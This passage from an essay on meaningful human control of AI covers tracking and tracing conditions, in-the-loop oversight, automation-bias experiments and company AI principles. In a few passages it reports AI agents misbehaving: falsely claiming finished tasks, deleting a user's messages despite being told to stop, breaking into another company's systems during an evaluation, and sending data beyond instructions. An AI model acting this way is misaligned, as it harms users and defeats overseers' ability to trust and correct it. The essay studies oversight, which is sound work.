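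This arrangement can still fail if the software company's contract disclaims all liability and keeps the model secret. The bank then pays for errors it cannot inspect or fix, and the company has no financial reason to fix them. The bank can best prevent this before it signs, when it can still insist on access to test results, a right to suspend the model, and an agreement that the company will share the cost of errors. Small credit unions may be unable to get these terms even if large banks can.

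## What a person needs in order to be in control

A bank that wins the right to suspend a rented model still needs somebody who can tell when to suspend it. Philosophers would say that this person has *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 argued that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the principle, but neither they nor weapons designers had a detailed account of what it required.

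*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of such control, meant for cars and other machines as well as weapons. It begins with people who take part in a process without controlling it. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack but has no information that would let him decide otherwise. An officer may have real influence over a weapon and still misjudge what it can do. The paper rules out such cases with two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza, the philosophers from whom Matthias took his control condition.

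### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. For example, if a commander would call off an attack because children are near the target, a weapon that meets the condition would hold its fire when children are there.

For a person to be in control, the system has to detect the facts that matter, and good test results don't guarantee that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it had learned to detect snow and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

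The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

One person must meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the army is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, even though nobody has lied or been lazy. The same could happen at the bank. A data scientist might know that the loan model is unreliable for contract workers but think refusals are the lending department's responsibility, while the head of lending accepts that responsibility but believes the model treats everyone alike.

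### A car that brakes well

Baum and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci that makes the two conditions easy to test. A self-driving car slows, merges and gives way perfectly, but takes no account of its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The car responds to *proximal* reasons, which bear on the next few seconds, but not to *distal* reasons, such as plans and values, which give the trip its purpose.

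Suppose the passenger has just had a back operation and wants a slow ride home. The 12 km trip takes 14.4 minutes at 50 km/h and 24 minutes at 30 km/h. To test for tracking, she could make the trip twice, asking first for a slow ride and then for a fast one. If both trips take about 14 minutes, the car isn't tracking her wish, even if it brakes well.

The car does track the reasons of the lawmakers who set the speed limit and require drivers to stop for pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control by following the reasons of lawmakers or designers instead of its user's. Whether this car is under such control depends on whose reasons are relevant, a moral question that their definition leaves open. The passenger's wish for a gentle ride seems relevant, since it burdens other people little, but the car ought to ignore her if she wants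 to do 90 past a school.

Now suppose an engineer at the car company knows the car ignores such requests and accepts that passengers may fairly complain to her. This car meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition. The passenger still has a painful ride, but at least one person understands why and can fix it.

The reverse can also happen. The company adds a "gentle" setting, and the trip now takes 24 minutes. But the engineers who built the setting have left, and the remaining staff assume that passengers answer for the setting they choose. The passenger wrongly believes that "gentle" also makes the car leave more room for cyclists. The car tracks her wish for a slow trip, but no one is both able to foresee that the setting could be dangerous on a fast road and aware that this is their job. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the main purpose of tracing is to ensure that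 somebody can act before an accident, as well as answer for it afterwards.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack, has it under meaningful control. Her control makes her guilt clear but doesn't prevent the harm. People can also improve control over a machine by changing its surroundings. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists is easier to control on a road with a separate cycle lane.

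### In the loop, on the loop, or setting the limits

A person can exercise control at different moments. A *human in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect, like a loan officer who must sign every refusal before it goes out. A *human on the loop* watches the system work and can step in. In this role, the loan officer would see refusals appear on a screen and could stop them. Some researchers use the term *human over the loop* for a person who sets goals and limits before the system starts, for instance by ruling that the model may never refuse anyone on its own because of short contracts.

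Real systems mix the three. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which AI agents help scientists run large computations at one of three levels of independence. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it makes changes itself but needs the user's confirmation before it submits a computation or writes outside the user's project folders. At "autopilot", it does all of this without asking for confirmation.

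People set the boundary around the project folders beforehand because an agent that could write anywhere might alter the file that holds its own permissions. The user's control over everything else would then depend on the agent.

A person is in the loop when a system cannot act without their consent. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that people can remain technically in the loop, or legally liable for what a fast system does, and still lose the ability to steer it. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. The more a machine does alone, the more its supervisor has to do before it starts and after it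 stops.

### Specify, act, inspect, revise

*Anticipatory oversight*, as Baum and colleagues call it, puts most of the human effort into the periods before and after the agent works. In their example, a professor has an AI agent handle her correspondence. She first writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the situations in which it must hand the matter back to her. The agent then works without asking. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

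The professor needs the values because rules about single actions can miss a pattern. Suppose the agent receives 200 requests for meetings in a week, 60 of them from students, and declines 40, including 24 from students. Each refusal seems reasonable, because students tend to write at short notice, when the slot has usually gone. But it has turned away 40% of the students' requests and only about 11% of everyone else's. The professor considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this, but she couldn't have seen the pattern by approving the refusals one at a time.

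A human assistant would probably have known better, having picked up the department's priorities over years of working there. She could also have asked him whether he saw why students mattered. An AI agent has no such background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. So she has to write down things she would never need to tell a colleague, and she will discover some of them only when the agent gets them wrong.

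Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can fail. The table applies them to the professor's agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never wrote that students come first | The professor |
| Translation | The software can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | It turns "protect unpublished work" into a list of forbidden file names | The provider |
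| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while it works | It forwards a manuscript that the agenda told it to protect | The provider |
| Inspection | No one checks the record against the agenda | She skips the weekly review, or the record is unreadable | The professor, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

The division helps an investigator know what to look for, but it is less clear in practice. If the agent forwards the manuscript, the professor may say it broke her rule and the provider may say her rule was vague, and both may be partly right. Inspection also relies on an accurate record. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

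They don't claim that today's agents can meet their standard. They think people should hold off using an agent for high-risk work if its provider can't make it follow such an agenda and leave a readable record. This conclusion is demanding, but it keeps the theory from treating whatever oversight is available as enough.

### Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

For years, governments responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make things worse by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight would work before using an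 algorithm.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments since then, on hiring and lending, the two decisions that worry regulators most. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. They used the results to train two kinds of model: a "generic" kind that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" kind that used neither.

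In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had advice from a fair model, a third had advice from a generic one, and the rest had none. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well. The researchers told those with advice which type of model it came from and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

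The warning didn't help much. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without advice they had somewhat favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the difference between men and women but not the one between nationalities.

The professionals often went against the models' advice, however. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report no *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. This result is worse for oversight than simple obedience would have been, because the professionals ignored much of the useful information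 in the models' advice and still absorbed the prejudice.

The experiment used games and short tables of facts, so real recruiters, who can interview people, may do better. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer to women and men than an AI system's lists, and that the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. These lists may have been fairer because the recruiters could add candidates as well as accept or reject the AI's suggestions.

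### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine provides the clearest evidence on automation bias, because researchers can compare a doctor's reading with the right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations don't reliably protect doctors from this bias. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that showing them visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect.

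Recent trials with working systems had much less alarming results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. By the trial's strict definition, pathologists adopted its error and did worse as a result in only 12 of those. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, put the rate of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, although there were too few cases to be sure. It did seem to make the resulting errors more serious.

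Differences in participants' expertise and stake in the task may explain part of the gap. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine relied on online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that suited them. The radiologists don't fit this explanation, since they were experts reading mammograms. But they saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of cases, compared with about 2% for the lung pathologists. The radiologists' results therefore show how badly a good doctor can be misled, while the pathologists' results show how often this happened with a model that was usually right.

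The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A bank that makes its loan officer fill in a form to overturn an AI's refusal, but not to confirm one, should therefore expect her to confirm more refusals, including wrong ones.

### Approving what an agent does

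A person asked to approve an AI agent's action has to judge one step in a longer plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the person has a reason to refuse only if they know what happened several steps earlier.

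They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
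| The same facts, with the consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from the log to the one-sentence consequence might be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The study was small and exploratory, but approving more than half of the unsafe requests is a very poor result for the ordinary prompt, the kind many people now click through every day.

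If people are bad at approving single actions, having them set rules beforehand seems sensible. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

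The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on every action and 53.9% for the group with the AI model. The rules themselves let few unrequested actions through. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133.

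People who had chosen "never" saw no requests of that type, so those who did may have been more permissive from the start. But this can't explain the total, which counts everyone's actions. The size of the difference is uncertain because Yan's work is a single small study that did not assign people to groups fully at random.

The design of the rules probably made things worse. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable answer to such a coarse question. No one could inspect the day's results and rewrite the rules either, which is half of what Baum and colleagues recommend. The experiment does show that rules written in advance protect people only if they settle whether an action is allowed.

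### If the machine needs an expert beside it, why have the machine?

Matthias thought that having an expert check every result would defeat the purpose of automated diagnosis. He is largely right when it comes to approving each action. Suppose the professor's agent takes 60 actions an hour. If she spent 33.2 seconds on each, as the volunteers did with the best screen, she would be busy for 33 minutes of every hour. If she also judged as they did, she would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

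A person can oversee an AI system by checking only some of its results. Suppose a clinic uses a system to examine 500 tissue samples a week, and a pathologist needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take her nearly 42 hours, a full-time job. If she checks only the 40 about which the system is least certain, plus 20 picked at random, she needs five hours. The random samples are important because the system can be confident and wrong. In a year she would check 1,040 of them, and if the system were wrong about 2%, she would find around 21 errors, enough to notice a pattern and have the clinic change how it uses the system.

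Checking a sample of cases shows how often the system fails, but it doesn't protect a patient whose case nobody checked. The pathologist controls how the clinic uses the system, but not each diagnosis. Where a single mistake would be grave and irreversible, the clinic may have to check every case. Matthias's point then holds, and the system saves little work. The clinic may then have a good reason to use it as a second reader instead.

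### The illusion of control

A more troubling objection is that failed oversight can do harm by making people believe that somebody is in control. Baum and colleagues cite research on how nominal human decision-makers can lend legitimacy to decisions they never really controlled. People may not notice that they lack control themselves. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control in all three groups, including the one that let 60% of the unrequested actions through. The overseer can also end up with the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

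Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal could become oversight theatre, but reply that it at least makes a sham easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a list of boxes to tick, as does a review of the whole week's refusals from a signature on each. The professor also has to answer for harm even if her paperwork is perfect. This is a modest defence, because it works only if somebody checks.

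A better approach is to measure the overseer as well as the machine. The bank could slip 50 refusals it knows are wrong into the loan officer's files over a month. If she overturns 40, the bank has evidence that her review works. If she overturns only three, it should stop telling applicants that a person reviews every decision. The test is inexpensive and provides the evidence Green demands. Without a test like this, an organisation doesn't know whether its overseer is in control.

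### What control requires

The theory and the experiments suggest that a person needs five things to be in control. The table lists each one as a question about the bank's loan officer.

| Requirement | Question | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does she know where the model tends to go wrong, and what this decision will lead to? | She can't name a group of applicants it misjudges |
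| Time | Can she finish checking before the decision does harm? | She gets 200 refusals in a day |
| Authority | May she overrule the model or suspend it? | Every change needs her manager's signature |
| A working means of intervention | Does the system change course when she tells it to? | Nobody has tried the off switch this year |
| A reason to use it | Is she better off if she catches mistakes? | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

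A person needs enough time to review a decision before the system acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists agents that return control to the user only after they have begun or finished something serious. If an agent has already sent an email, the user can't call it back, however long they have to think. A person also needs both the authority to change a decision and the means to do so. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that if a doctor disputes an AI system's diagnosis, the system must let her change it and must then use the changed version. If the software later restores its own diagnosis, the doctor has no control, even with full formal authority.

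Intervention can fail even when a person has the knowledge, authority and motive to act. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She had all three, but her instruction was only text that the agent could ignore. A limit outside the agent, such as a mail account that doesn't let it delete anything, would have worked better. Such limits also need testing. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a "never" rule can block them, and in simulations it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

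People most often overlook the last requirement. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A loan officer in that position may see that the nurse would repay, and have ten minutes to spare and a working override button, but still let the refusal stand.

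The loan officer can't supply most of what she needs to be in control. The bank sets her workload and bonus, and the software company decides what she can see and whether the override button works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, and that designers must make this check possible. By the same reasoning, the loan officer should ask what the model gets wrong before she agrees to review its refusals, and the bank and its supplier must answer her.

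## How companies have interpreted the principle

Many companies have published principles that promise to keep people in control of AI or responsible for it. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone and internet company, is a good case to study in detail because it adopted nine AI guidelines early, in April 2018, and has since added a staff guide, supplier rules and an internal review. Its documents contain all three readings of "humans stay in control".

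### Deutsche Telekom's guidelines

Deutsche Telekom's *AI Guidelines* begin with the statement "The human always remains responsible." The company adds that its products come with "a clear definition of who is responsible for which AI system or feature", and that it knows who is in charge of anything it gets from partners. The seventh guideline covers control: "We are able to deactivate and stop AI systems at any time (kill switch)." The company also claims it can reset a system to remove false or biased data.

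The seventh guideline is a factual claim about an ability the company has, and an engineer could test it by trying the switches. Customers will probably also take it as a promise to keep that ability. The first guideline is also worded as a fact, but declaring that "the human" is responsible for a system doesn't make anyone responsible. Somebody has to appoint a particular person, so the promise to define clearly who is responsible for each system matters much more than the declaration.

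Deutsche Telekom has changed the wording of its promise of control. The heading was "We maintain control" in 2018. *Artificial intelligence is more than a technology* uses "We stay in control" and explains it as being ready to intervene to prevent or reduce harm. In the company's bilingual staff guide, the German heading is "Wir behalten den Überblick", which means roughly "we keep track of things". This promises less than control and is probably easier to fulfil, since a loan officer can keep track of every refusal on a screen without having the power to stop one.

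### An "almost impossible undertaking"

Manuela Mackert, the company's chief compliance officer until July 2021, wrote that experts at the time considered the promise to define who is responsible for which system "an almost impossible undertaking in practice", but that the company was taking it on anyway.

She didn't explain why it is so hard, but the difficulty depends on what the responsible person has to be able to do. Mackert wanted developers to understand how and why their system reached a decision. By that standard, a company could hardly name anyone for a large neural network. Naming a contact, however, is easy. Deutsche Telekom's staff guide, *AI Engineering and Usage*, asks each team to record a person's name, work e-mail address and work telephone number before a project starts. This is normally the product owner, who has the main responsibility for the project. After launch, the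 product owner names someone for the system's whole working life, and anyone who leaves has to be replaced.

The rule about successors is useful because the bank that lost everyone who understood its model would still have a named person responsible for it, though that person might understand the model no better than anyone else. To address this, the guide requires teams to tell the responsible person about possible risks and what to do after an incident.

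The named person's duty is also narrower than the 2018 slogan implies. The guide makes them responsible for ensuring that the system complies with laws and company policies. If a system complies with all of these and still treats a customer unfairly, the named person has done everything the guide requires. The customer may not be able to find out who that person is. The guide sets "no formal requirement" for recording the name. It suggests a project wiki and says only that the project team should be able to find the name easily. It does recommend giving users an e-mail address or telephone number for reporting bias.

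Employees get mixed messages about their own responsibility. According to the guide, following it will help them minimise their personal liability, which should reassure anyone worried about ending up in Elish's moral crumple zone. But the five-question self-test in Deutsche Telekom's *A look at our action areas* includes "Am I prepared to take full responsibility for the use of AI?" Few employees can honestly say yes if they use a model that someone else trained and that they can't inspect, and those who say yes just to get on with the job accept blame without gaining any control over the model.

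### A switch for every system

Mackert wanted an emergency switch for every AI system, whether it looks for tumours or predicts when a network needs maintenance. But a company also needs to be able to do the work without the system. If a clinic no longer employs enough pathologists to examine its samples without the AI, switching it off will make patients wait, so the manager will be tempted to leave it running even when its results are doubtful.

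Switching off an AI system does not undo harm it has already caused. Suppose a telephone company's billing model starts wrongly disconnecting 40 customers a day, and staff notice after 12 days. Switching the model off would prevent further disconnections but leave 480 customers without service. Deutsche Telekom's staff guide recommends a further option, which is to return a system to its initial state and erase everything it has learned. This would remove a fault the model had picked up in use, along with anything useful it had learned, but it still wouldn't reconnect anyone. Somebody would have to find the 480 customers, explain what happened and put it right.

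Resetting a system is harder when another company owns the model. *Deutsche Telekom AG*, a 2026 assessment by Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on their published policies, mentions a five-year AI deal with Google Cloud and a phone with a built-in Perplexity chatbot. Deutsche Telekom can presumably stop using a partner's model, but it can't normally erase what the model learned in training. Relying more on partners therefore makes its promise to reset systems harder to keep than its promise to stop them.

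### AI as a neutral tool

Deutsche Telekom bases the nine rules in its *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* on the idea that AI is at first only a tool and "neutral in itself", so people have to make sure they use it well. The company is using a factual claim about AI to support holding people responsible. If the tool is neutral, any good or harm must come from the people who use it.

The claim is wrong about trained systems. The bank's loan model was biased against people on short contracts before any loan officer had used it. Deutsche Telekom's own staff guide describes a mortgage model that predicts older people are more likely to default and so reduces lending to them, which society and the courts might regard as illegal age discrimination. A careful, well-meaning user can't make that model neutral, so the people who chose its data and objective have to change it.

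The company doesn't need to claim that AI is a neutral tool to hold people responsible for it. Bryson holds people responsible for AI because they made it, and that reasoning applies equally to biased and neutral systems. Suppliers can also use the claim of neutrality to shift responsibility from a system's designers to its buyers.

### What Deutsche Telekom does now

According to Deutsche Telekom's *Supplier compliance*, the company has required suppliers of AI products to comply with the guidelines since 2020 and expects them to demand the same of their subcontractors. New suppliers must comply to be approved, and Deutsche Telekom says it monitors existing ones. The 2024 version of its *Supplier Code of Conduct* refers to the guidelines and is attached to supplier contracts.

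This gives the promise some force, because a supplier that breaks it risks losing a large customer. But the supplier owes the duty to Deutsche Telekom, and a subscriber harmed by the supplier's system isn't a party to the contract. The guidelines are also broad. A supplier can tell whether it has built a stop switch much more easily than whether its system serves "the best possible outcome", another phrase from the 2018 text.

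Wisselink (2025) writes in *More than technology* that every AI system in the company has to pass through a Digital Ethics Assessment. Wisselink, who manages AI products at the subsidiary T-Systems, describes it as a standard procedure that centrally records and reviews all AI models and uses. If it works as he describes, it solves part of Mackert's problem, because a company can't name who is responsible for a system it doesn't know it has. But he doesn't say how many systems the reviewers have changed or refused, so an outsider can't tell whether the review is demanding or passes everything.

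Deutsche Telekom calls its nine guidelines binding, but *What this means for our employees* describes the staff guide to applying them as "voluntary". This is defensible if the compulsory assessment catches teams that ignore the guide. Otherwise, the company is bound only to general promises, since the practical steps for keeping them are optional.

In 2018, Deutsche Telekom also promised to take great care to prevent "black boxes" in its own AI. Seven years later, Wisselink acknowledges that many models are black boxes and still difficult to explain. Deutsche Telekom's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025* lists hard-to-understand automated decisions among the risks of new technology and warns of liability for opaque or distorted systems. The company is therefore more candid about the limits of its control in its risk reporting than in the guidelines it shows customers.

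### Forty German companies

Deutsche Telekom has done more than most of its peers, at least on paper. In *Towards AI Governance in DAX40* (2026), Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens examined the 40 companies in Germany's main share index. They searched company websites, annual reports and other public sources in autumn 2023 and again a year later, after the EU's AI Act had come into force, and found little difference. They collected 95 documents and checked the guidelines among them for eight topics, including explainability, accountability, employees' health and job losses.

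| Type of guideline | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None published | 21 | Adidas, Munich Re, Zalando |
| Principles with little detail | 8 | Airbus, Deutsche Bank, Siemens |
| Detailed principles with measures to apply them | 11 | BMW, Deutsche Telekom, SAP |

Twenty-one of the companies, just over half, had published no AI guidelines, although six of them mentioned internal ones. Deutsche Telekom was the only company whose guidelines covered all eight topics in depth.

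All 11 companies in the most detailed group address accountability, which Obermann and colleagues define as having systems and routines, such as checklists, that ensure reliability and promote responsibility. A company can meet this definition without naming a responsible person for each system. Obermann and colleagues don't count how many guidelines name somebody, but they report that the companies in this group state "in some cases" who has to develop the principles further and make sure people follow them. At Continental, a maker of tyres and car parts, "AI owners" do this. These owners may still not have to answer to a driver whom the company's software has harmed.

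The study measures what companies publish, so a firm with strict but unpublished rules looks worse than one with an attractive web page. Obermann and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only examining a company's internal processes could show whether its guidelines work. They also expect smaller companies to have done less than the 40 studied.

### IBM, Google and Microsoft

Deutsche Telekom promises one responsible person per system, whereas IBM spreads accountability more widely. IBM's *Accountability*, a guide for designers and developers, holds "every person involved in the creation of AI at any step" accountable, along with the companies that invest in it, but only for *considering* the system's impact. An engineer who thought carefully about a loan model's unfair refusals and then released it anyway would meet this standard.

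If everyone is accountable, a victim still doesn't know whom to ask. IBM quotes a journalist's summary of a 2018 survey in which nearly half of developers thought that the people creating AI should consider its consequences: "Not the bosses. Not the middle managers. The coders." It is odd for a company to display this quotation, since bosses usually set the deadlines and decide whether to release a product. IBM also advises designers to understand where the company's responsibility ends, because they may not control how a client uses their tool. This is a version of the control condition, and a supplier could easily use it to excuse itself when a client's use causes harm.

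IBM gives more practical guidance, telling teams to keep detailed records of their design decisions and to check that newcomers can understand them. In its example of a hotel assistant, guests can turn the AI off at any time. Deutsche Telekom reserves that control for itself, and the nurse applying for a loan cannot withdraw her application from the model and have a person decide instead.

In its AI principles of June 2018, Google said its technologies would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". It also promised to design systems that give people suitable opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, and it listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced these principles with a shorter set. It now promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in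 line with users' goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new set omits the list of excluded uses and no longer mentions appeals, which would let people challenge a decision rather than only comment on it.

In both versions, the word "appropriate" lets Google decide how much control is enough. That might mean having a person approve each action in one case and conducting a yearly review in another. Some flexibility is reasonable for a company whose products range from spam filters to medical software, but nobody can show that Google has broken its promise if Google decides what the promise requires.

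In a 2023 article on AI governance, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also described human control as a duty, writing that "we must always ensure that AI remains under human control". He added that those who design and operate machines should stay accountable "to everyone else". That is generous but vague, since accountability in Bovens's sense requires a particular forum, and "everyone else" is too broad a group to act as one.

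Microsoft's internal *Responsible AI Standard*, published in 2022, is more practical. It requires teams to identify the people who will oversee a system and to design the system so that these people know when and how to override it. Teams must also help them stay alert to automation bias. These requirements cover much of the knowledge and some of the means the loan officer needs, but not the time or the motive.

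### Instructions for the model

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written documents about human control of their models. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 to train its model, Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee" AI. Claude may disagree with the people overseeing it and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction through deception, sabotage or attempts to escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude could have harmful values without anyone knowing, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

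The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used". It says models must not treat their own survival or avoiding shutdown as goals. It also ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of companies that build on its models, and those companies' instructions above users'. This ranking puts OpenAI and its customers in control rather than humanity as a whole, because it leaves out people who are affected by the models but don't use them.

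Both documents address the duty to keep control to the system that people are supposed to control. If machines can't bear responsibility, as Matthias assumes, this instruction can't transfer any duty from the company to the model. It is better understood as a design decision about what to reward in training. Whether the training worked then has to be tested. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic, at least, does not try to pass its responsibility on. It writes in the constitution that competition and limited time affect how it builds Claude, but that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

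The table sorts the main promises by their operative words.

| Company | Operative words | Reading | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | "The human always remains responsible" | Assignment of responsibility | The named person owes the company compliance with laws and policies |
| Deutsche Telekom | "We are able to deactivate and stop" | Factual claim | Developers owe the company a working switch |
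| IBM | "accountable for considering" | Assignment of responsibility, for forethought only | Everyone involved owes careful thought, to no one in particular |
| Google, 2018 | "human direction and control" | Duty to keep control | Google owes people feedback, explanations and appeals |
| Google, 2025 | "human oversight" | Duty to keep control | Google owes oversight and feedback, but no appeal |
| Microsoft | "remains under human control" | Duty to keep control | Designers and operators answer to "everyone else" |
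| Anthropic | "not undermining" oversight | Duty to keep control | Anthropic asks Claude not to resist legitimate correction |
| OpenAI | "Humanity should be in control" | Duty to keep control | OpenAI tells its models to obey it first, then business customers, then users |

### Public relations or changed practice?

Critics often dismiss such principles as advertising, and some evidence from Deutsche Telekom supports this view. Mackert insisted that digital ethics was not "a marketing aspect", but also wrote of the company's commercial interest in being trusted. Deutsche Telekom now sells digital ethics consulting and a certification seal for AI, and offers sales training that presents an ethical mindset as a competitive advantage. A company that earns money from its reputation for ethics has a reason to publish good principles whether or not it follows them.

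A company can profit from publishing AI principles and still keep them, so evidence of what people do after reading them is more important than whether the company benefits. In 2018, the software researchers Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. This had no observable effect on the answers. The result is a good reason to doubt that a page of principles changes much without a compulsory review, but the experiment used written cases and a general code, so it doesn't show that such a review would fail.

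Companies have sometimes given up business because of their principles. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It told Bloomberg that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, although it also lacked some of the government certifications it needed. Withdrawing is better evidence of commitment than any statement of values. But a company can follow its principles sincerely for years and still rewrite them when they become inconvenient, and Google later removed the ban on weapons that had made its principles much stricter.

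Deutsche Telekom's supplier rules and compulsory assessment also look like real changes in practice, because they turn the guidelines into procedures that someone has to complete before a contract or a launch. But almost all the evidence for them comes from the company. That evidence would be far more convincing if the company published how many systems had failed the assessment, and why.

### Is there a forum outside the company?

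Deutsche Telekom's assessment isn't an outside forum in Bovens's sense, because the company's own staff run it and can't do much if the board overrules them. In 2018, the company also promised that its AI would be "auditable", meaning that somebody could examine it, but the promise doesn't require anyone to do so.

The company hires independent auditing firms to test whether its compliance system works against corruption. These firms examined the parent company and eight subsidiaries in 2024 and another 12 subsidiaries in 2025. Auditors could check in the same way whether each AI system has a named owner and a working switch, both of which are easier to verify than the absence of bribery.

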